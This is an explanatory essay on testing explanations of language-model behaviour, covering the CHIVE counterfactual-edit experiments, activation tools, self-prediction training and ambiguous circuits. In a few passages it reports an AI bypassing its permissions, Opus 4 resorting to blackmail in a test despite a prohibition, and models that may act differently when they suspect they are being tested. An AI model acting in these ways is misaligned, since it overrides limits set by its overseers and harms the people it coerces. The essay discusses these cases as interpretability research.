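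### A function with misleading names

These studies used short questions with two possible answers. In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system for running the same test on odd behavior in ordinary conversations.

CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behavior and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it. Another model uses that question to grade every later response. An Opus agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behavior occurs. Finally, an independent instance of Opus scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. This judge may share the agent's blind spots, but it cannot change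 the measured rates.

In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function takes a random fraction $r$, at least 0 and less than 1, and returns

$$\lfloor r \times \text{max} \rfloor + \text{min}$$

With `max` set to 10 and `min` to 2, the first term can be anything from 0 to 9, so the function returns values from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the upper limit as if `max` set it, saying for example that the results run from 2 to 9. The agent suspected that the names caused the error and tried several edits.

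| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| `max` and `min` renamed `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Only `max` renamed | 17% |
| Only `min` renamed | 7% |
| Renamed `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Rest of the script removed | 93% |
| Comment added explaining what the two numbers do | 73% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

The error depends mostly on the two names appearing together. This is Scriven's method of ruling out other causes, except that the agent could rerun the event without each possible cause. The experiments support a counterfactual claim about the names but do not show how the names affect Gemma's computation.

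The explanations from these investigations are less reliable than the measurements. A shortened version of this one says that Gemma relied on the names "rather than tracing the arithmetic", but the full report says that Gemma traced each step correctly and then contradicted itself when it summarized the range. Both explanations predict that renaming will fix the error, so that experiment cannot show which is right. The researchers therefore use only the measured effects of edits as correct answers, and do not assume that the explanations are true.

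### Giving the predictor a tool

From each investigation, the researchers took up to four claims that an edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible, because each describes an edit the agent thought worth trying. The researchers removed claims with vague causes, irreproducible effects, or edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

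In the transcript-only baseline, a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that a claim was true. Other predictors could also make up to five requests to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural language autoencoder translates an activation into prose. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of labeled features.

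Each score below is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Evidence available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

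No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The researchers varied how many requests Opus could make and how many tokens it could inspect, but the tools never improved its score by more than 0.004. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, without success. The tools did not help with claims about Qwen3 8B either.

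All three tools had done well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a quirk and hide it. If a model was trained to hide a word, for instance, the word may show up in its activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. In the CHIVE cases, the cause is already in the prompt, which the transcript-only predictor also has, and the hard part is telling which of the prompt's many details mattered.

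### The missing "because"

The tools' outputs almost always described both the feature of the prompt that the edit would change and the behavior it might affect. They hardly ever included the causal link between the two, which Gardiner thought critics would attack. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions included a statement that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Checking its descriptions of every token, not just the tokens the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

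Weaker clues were more common. At least one description supported the proposed link for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by only 0.001, so they mostly overlapped with what a careful reader already knew.

Sometimes the descriptions suggested a plausible but wrong explanation. A user asked Gemma, acting as an assistant connected to the streaming site Twitch, what kinds of goals streamers set. The user didn't name a channel, but Gemma looked up "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped the lookup. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers. Without the descriptions, the predictor had traced the name to the default setting and gave a 0.56 probability that changing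 it would affect the behavior. After reading them, it lowered that probability to 0.32.

In another case, the descriptions helped. Gemma was asked for a small model to run a chatbot and recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The predictor saw no sign in the descriptions that Gemma represented MiniLM's limitation, so it correctly predicted that the edit would not change the recommendation.

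In that case, the absence of a cause from the descriptions was informative, but often it was not, because a tool that usually omits causal links gives little reason to think that no link exists. With the natural language autoencoder, the predictor became more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

Predictions could also fail to improve because the predictor makes poor use of the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models can predict a classifier's outputs quite well while making little use of explanations. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong half the time. A model given only the task and the names of the categories still predicted the classifier's output in over 70% of cases on several datasets,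 so it must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Two explanations of how the classifier recognized dentists, one listing words about dentistry and the other listing words about professors, led to equally good predictions.

The CHIVE predictors did use their tools, which changed their yes-or-no answers on 8% to 16% of claims. A better reader might still learn more from the same descriptions. The activations might also lack the information, and finding it might require tracing a circuit. The researchers did not test attribution graphs, and they excluded methods that alter activations because those come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict. Their result therefore counts against three ways of reading activations, not mechanistic explanation in general.

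People who use these tools often defend them as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. The researchers examined four cases in which the natural language autoencoder had suggested a cause, including the rigged calculator and the replies in Russian. They described only the behavior to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For each behavior, both models included the published cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Whoever wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made them easier to guess. Still, these results are a reason to ask a model for guesses before crediting a tool with a discovery.

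### Beliefs that imply a counterfactual

Anyone who can run this test can rerun the model to see what an edit does, so nobody needs a tool to answer these questions. Most of the behaviors are also simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. They stand in for harder cases where no one can run a clean experiment.

Simple behavior can still have a cause that is hard to spot. Qwen3 8B, with reasoning turned on, had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought mentioned that the show had been very popular. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen chose it only four times. Like the shoppers' explanations for their choice of stockings, Qwen's reason left out position. An activation tool could in principle have revealed that position mattered, but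 the tools again gave no overall advantage on this version of the test.

Developers often use such tools to find out what a model believed. Anthropic's summary of *Would this change your answer?* gives an example from one of its own safety reports, which said that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This seems to describe a state, which a tool might detect, but it reassures readers only if they also infer that the model would not have bypassed its permissions if it had thought this was forbidden. If the model would have done it anyway, the belief may have been real but had no effect on what it did.

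Finding an internal representation of "allowed" is evidence that the model believed its action was allowed, but not evidence of what it would have done without that belief. Researchers could test that by rerunning the task with a clear prohibition. In Anthropic's blackmail test, a direct prohibition made blackmail by Opus 4 less common but did not stop it. A belief that blackmail was allowed would be a poor explanation for the runs where it still happened. The drop is harder to interpret, because besides correcting a belief, a prohibition can give a model a new reason to obey or make it suspect a test.

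Timing matters too, because researchers often examine activations after the model has acted, and a representation of having deceived someone is different from an earlier intention to do so. According to the summary, causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence", and readers can't tell how much the tools contributed to most case studies in safety reports because those studies lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript.

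One of the researchers views the tools more favorably in a commentary published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. He calls the test fair and the result a reason to trust the tools less, but thinks they could help most where changing the prompt is impractical. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone because it privately suspects it is being tested. Checking this by changing the prompt would require a scenario that gives the model a chance to kill a person and still looks real to it, which is very hard to build. His argument gives a reason to want the tools in such cases, but no evidence that they work there.

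### Training models to predict themselves

The researchers also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They gave a model one of its own transcripts and a description of an edit, and trained it to predict whether the edit would change its behavior. Opus had investigated the smaller model, Qwen3 8B, so training could have passed on some of Opus's knowledge. The larger model, Qwen3.5 397B, had investigated itself, which rules out that explanation in its case.

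On claims from new investigations, both trained models came within 0.03 of the score Opus 4.8 got by reading the same transcripts. A different model trained on the same claims predicted just as well, so the improvement probably comes from learning how the model tends to behave rather than from access to its own computation.

The training also carried over to planted hints, which it had not targeted. In one test, users asked whether a Reddit poster was in the wrong and added their own opinion. In the other, a multiple-choice question came with a suggested answer. The model had always given the suggested answer, but in half the cases it would have given the same answer without the hint. The table shows how often each model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer, first for cases where it would and then for cases where it wouldn't.

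| Who predicted | Reddit posts: true / false | Multiple choice: true / false |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 100% / 100% | 99% / 99% |
| Qwen3 8B, after training | 82% / 9% | 83% / 53% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3 8B | 67% / 12% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, before training | 0% / 0% | 19% / 1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, after training | 11% / 0% | 45% / 1% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5 397B | 32% / 3% | 62% / 3% |

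Before training, the smaller model reported that the hint had influenced it almost every time, so its reports didn't help a user tell when the hint had mattered. After training, it did very well on the Reddit posts and much less well on multiple choice. The larger model still rarely reported any influence. Its reports of influence were highly reliable, but on the Reddit posts it missed 89% of the cases in which the hint had mattered.

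In earlier training of this kind, *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewarded models for reasoning that helped another model predict their answers to altered questions. Prediction accuracy rose by 35 points when the change removed a planted hint, but by only 2 points for more varied changes. Success on hints is therefore weak evidence that a model can explain its other behavior. The CHIVE result is more encouraging because its training began with varied behavior and the improvement transferred to hints.

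A yes-or-no answer is useful only to someone who has already thought of the right edit. A free-form explanation could name a cause nobody had suspected, so the researchers also trained the models to describe the causes found in the investigations. This worked less well. When the researchers asked the larger model why it had given an answer, its accuracy at citing the hint as a cause only when the hint had mattered rose from 0.59 to 0.68, compared with 0.64 for Opus. The smaller model did not improve. On the Reddit posts, after training, it cited the hint as a cause in 84% of the cases where the hint had mattered and 82% of those where it hadn't.

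The researchers then gave the trained models' explanations of other behavior to several observers. With the explanations, weak observers predicted the effects of edits better than with the transcript alone, but strong observers did worse. The explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behavior, and many were wrong. Mayne and colleagues' more favorable result may be due to an easier task. Their models had to explain a choice between two answers based on a short list of features, whereas a CHIVE transcript is often more than a thousand tokens long, and the cause might be anywhere in it.

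## When several circuits fit the same network

A circuit diagram can be as specific and as wrong as the prose explanations that misled strong observers. The error is easy to miss because researchers usually stop looking once they find a circuit that reproduces the behavior and passes some tests. Critics could compare the two opposite histories of the Dust Bowl because both were in print, but a published circuit may have alternatives that nobody has looked for.

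In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to go through the candidate explanations one by one, then counted how many passed the field's own tests.

### One small network, thousands of explanations

Their main example is a network that computes "exclusive or", or XOR. It receives two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

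One common research strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit in the network by deleting everything else, and 85 of them still gave the right answer every time. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a cutoff and counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. An interpretation passed if each gate's value always followed from the values of the gates feeding it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 passing interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

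A circuit from another of their XOR networks, with 24 interpretations, shows how this can happen. Call the two neurons in its second hidden layer P and Q. The published cutoffs imply these activations:

| Inputs | Activation of P | Activation of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Between 0.151 and 0.397 | Between 0.777 and 0.987 |
| One 0, one 1 | Below 0.151 | Above 0.987 |
| Both 1 | Above 0.397 | Below 0.777 |

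P has three levels of activation, but a gate has only two values, so the interpretation depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.151, P means "the inputs are equal", and with 0.397, it means "both inputs are 1". Likewise, Q can mean "not both are 1" or "exactly one is 1".

The recorded activations therefore fit two different accounts of the circuit. Either P detects that the inputs are equal and the output neuron inverts P's signal, or Q already computes the correct output and the output neuron copies it.

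A researcher could distinguish the two accounts by running the network on 0 and 1 while replacing P's activation with the one from a run on 1 and 1. The output should change from 1 to 0 if the output neuron reverses P, and stay at 1 if it copies Q. The search for gates did not include this experiment. The count of 24 interpretations also overstates the disagreement, because some of them differ only in how a gate would treat a combination of values that no input produces.

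The other common strategy does use such experiments. Researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that could hold its intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on the main network:

$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot(A \land B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (\lnot A \land B) \lor (A \land \lnot B)$$

The formula on the left works out "at least one" and "not both", then combines them. The one on the right works out "only B" and "only A", and answers 1 if either holds. To test a match between a step and some neurons, the researchers copy those neurons' activations from a run on input $s$ into a run on input $b$. They make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree. With four possible inputs there are 16 pairs, so the score is

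$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network}(b \leftarrow s) = \text{algorithm}(b \leftarrow s)\big]$$

In all, 159 ways of matching the algorithms' steps to neurons had a perfect score of 1, including some for each algorithm. By this test, the network runs both algorithms, although they share no intermediate step.

The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger but also perform many tasks, so these trends alone don't show how ambiguous their circuits are.

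### Scar, Simba and twelve neurons

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem persists in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) measures it in a common kind of demonstration. The interpretability company Goodfire gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" at a probability of 0.91.

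Yavuz produced a similar effect in three smaller models by asking who killed the father of the film's main character. He chose 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" He then tried all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets. Four neurons were enough to make Qwen3-1.7B prefer "Simba", while Gemma-3-1B needed seven and Llama-3.2-1B eight.

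Yavuz did the same with other two-step questions. Where the full group of 12 changed the answer, he often found two subsets that shared no neurons and could each change it alone. A paper could have presented either subset as "the neurons" behind the answer. He found such pairs for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. They were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, though he chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data.

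Even a group of neurons that affects the answer more than random neurons do may have little to do with the subject of the question. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that affected how Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also did almost nothing, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The model needed these neurons to be active, but they apparently didn't carry information about which city to name.

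In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a similar lack of specificity across six tasks and five models. When they built circuits from attention heads and whole banks of neurons, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit did. Circuits built from individual neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent within it.

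### The Donkey Kong transistor

Neuroscientists also infer what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong without it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how reliable this and other standard methods are by applying them to a chip that engineers already understood completely. They simulated the processor used in early Atari and Apple machines and treated three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, as its behaviors.

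One test disabled a single transistor at a time. Some transistors were essential for one game but not for the others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game, but a researcher who knew nothing about chips might have concluded that some were specific to *Donkey Kong*. Other methods found real patterns in the chip's activity but also failed to reveal how it processes information.

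The test result was correct, since disabling that transistor does stop *Donkey Kong*, but it would be a mistake to infer the transistor's function from the game that stopped. Jonas and Kording could check that inference against the chip's design, whereas nobody has a design for a language model that would expose the same mistake.

### Opening a pathway the model does not use

An intervention can also change the output by making the network do something it doesn't normally do. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how this can happen when researchers change an activation along one direction only. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure how far the activations for prompts A and B extend along it, then copying that part of A into B gives

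$$h_B' = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

Suppose an activation consists of just two numbers. The first depends on the prompt, but no later part of the network reads it. Later parts do read the second, but it is 0 on every normal prompt. Let prompt A give $(1, 0)$ and prompt B give $(-1, 0)$, and choose the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Then $p_A - p_B = \sqrt{2}$, and

$$h_B' = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

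The second number is now 1, so the output can change, and the researcher may conclude that this direction carries the difference between the prompts. But the second number was 0 for both prompts, so copying the whole activation from A would not have changed it or the output.

Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in GPT-2 Small, using sentences about Mary and John like those Dahiya and Blondin later gave to Pythia. The model tracks which name came first, and the researchers searched one layer's neurons for a direction that carried this information. Changing activations along the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that later components don't read, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Replacing the layer's entire activation made the preference slightly stronger.

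They also found a direction in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) that passed the same checks. Changing activations along it reversed the model's preference on average, and the preference still reversed when they removed the unread part or replaced the whole activation. Earlier attention heads already known to carry information about the names' positions wrote to this direction.

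The illusion was stronger for facts. In many layers of GPT-2 XL, altering a single direction could change where the model located a landmark, even though replacing the whole activation there had almost no effect. This may explain why researchers had earlier been able to edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it.

### A dead fish and a random network

In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects many similar results. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested a huge number of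 locations without correcting for false positives.

In a similar demonstration, the researchers gave random weights to BERT, an older language model. A probe trained on its activations could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. According to their survey, sparse autoencoders find features that look interpretable in random networks, and searches for circuits and algorithms succeed there too.

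The comparison with the salmon is inexact because a dead brain contains no information about photographs, while a random network's activations still depend on the words it receives, and words like "awful" reveal a good deal about a review. The probe therefore detects information that is present in the activations, but this doesn't show that the network has learned anything about sentiment.

The researchers propose a null test, which repeats the whole analysis on random versions of the network. If $T$ is the score on the trained network and $T_b$ the score on random version $b$ out of $B$, the estimated p-value is

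$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B + 1}$$

In trained BERT, every layer predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than random versions of the network. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better. With just 20 random versions, the lowest possible p-value was $1/21 \approx 0.048$, and a single random network that matched the trained one would raise it to 0.095. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that training taught BERT nothing about sentiment.

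A null test removes explanations that would fit a network with no training, but cannot choose among those that remain. For this reason, the researchers also want to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. Someone first specifies which questions $q$ the explanation should answer and how to measure errors. The quality of an explanation $e$ is then its average error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

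If several explanations tie for the lowest error, researchers should report all of them to show the remaining uncertainty. The two accounts of P and Q tie if the questions cover only ordinary runs of the network, but adding a question about what happens when someone replaces P's activation breaks the tie. So whether researchers can narrow the explanations to one depends partly on which questions they ask.

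### Is there one true explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an explanation can be faithful to a network in a well-defined sense. They distinguish behavioral faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which depends on how closely the activations an explanation predicts at each layer match the network's own.

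This standard is stricter than the one used in the search for logic gates. Both accounts of P give it two values, but its activation has three levels, so a description with all three would match better. The difficulty is deciding how close the match must be, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept depends on what the explanation is for. If a loose match is enough, both accounts pass again, but a perfect match requires nearly all of the network's own arithmetic, which is what people wanted explained.

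They also argue that the ideal explanation is unique, drawing on the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism. This argument holds that a theory's success in predicting new results would be a miracle unless the theory were at least roughly true. It is weak when many incompatible explanations succeed equally well. But fitting four known inputs is hardly a new prediction, so the XOR results don't refute the argument. Even if every network has one true explanation, researchers need evidence that they have found it.

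Pragmatists reply that explanations need only help people predict and control a model. Two developers who find different circuits can each use their own to stop a harmful behavior, and it may not matter which circuit is right. Méloux and Portet's team compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results.

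Most rival circuits, however, lead to different predictions in some situations. The accounts of P and Q agree on every normal run but disagree about a simple swap, so a developer who chose the wrong one would wrongly predict the effect of changing P. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the more general objection that success on one set of prompts is weak evidence about others unless it rules out explanations that would succeed there and fail elsewhere. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on one version of a task explained other versions in fewer than half of the pairs tested. Pragmatists can accept all this, but they then have to test prediction and control in the situations where they intend to rely on them.

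Another proposal is to trust an explanation only when several kinds of evidence support it. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 Small is a good example because the researchers knew which heads wrote to it, which heads read it, and what happened when they changed it. Agreement between methods is less convincing when they share a weakness. For example, two searches that optimize for a change in the output could both find a dormant pathway.

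### What a rival circuit cannot overturn

If researchers find another circuit that fits the same network, the measured effect of an intervention still holds, but only for the model, prompt and change tested. For example, any other account of Haiku's addition has to explain why suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed its answer. An intervention can also produce a real effect through a pathway that is usually dormant, so the experiment needs further checks before it counts as evidence of how the model normally works.

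Evidence that a circuit is enough to change an answer doesn't establish that the model needs it. In Yavuz's work, two groups of neurons with none in common could each change an answer on their own. Other research has found that disabling one component may cause another to take over its work, so a component can matter in normal operation even if removing it changes nothing.

The claim to have found *the* algorithm is the most open to challenge, because it implies that no incompatible account fits equally well. To support it, researchers would have to construct serious alternative accounts, find interventions for which the accounts predict different results, and run those interventions on new prompts. Few papers do this. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the methods had shown, often because of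 a short phrase such as "the circuit".
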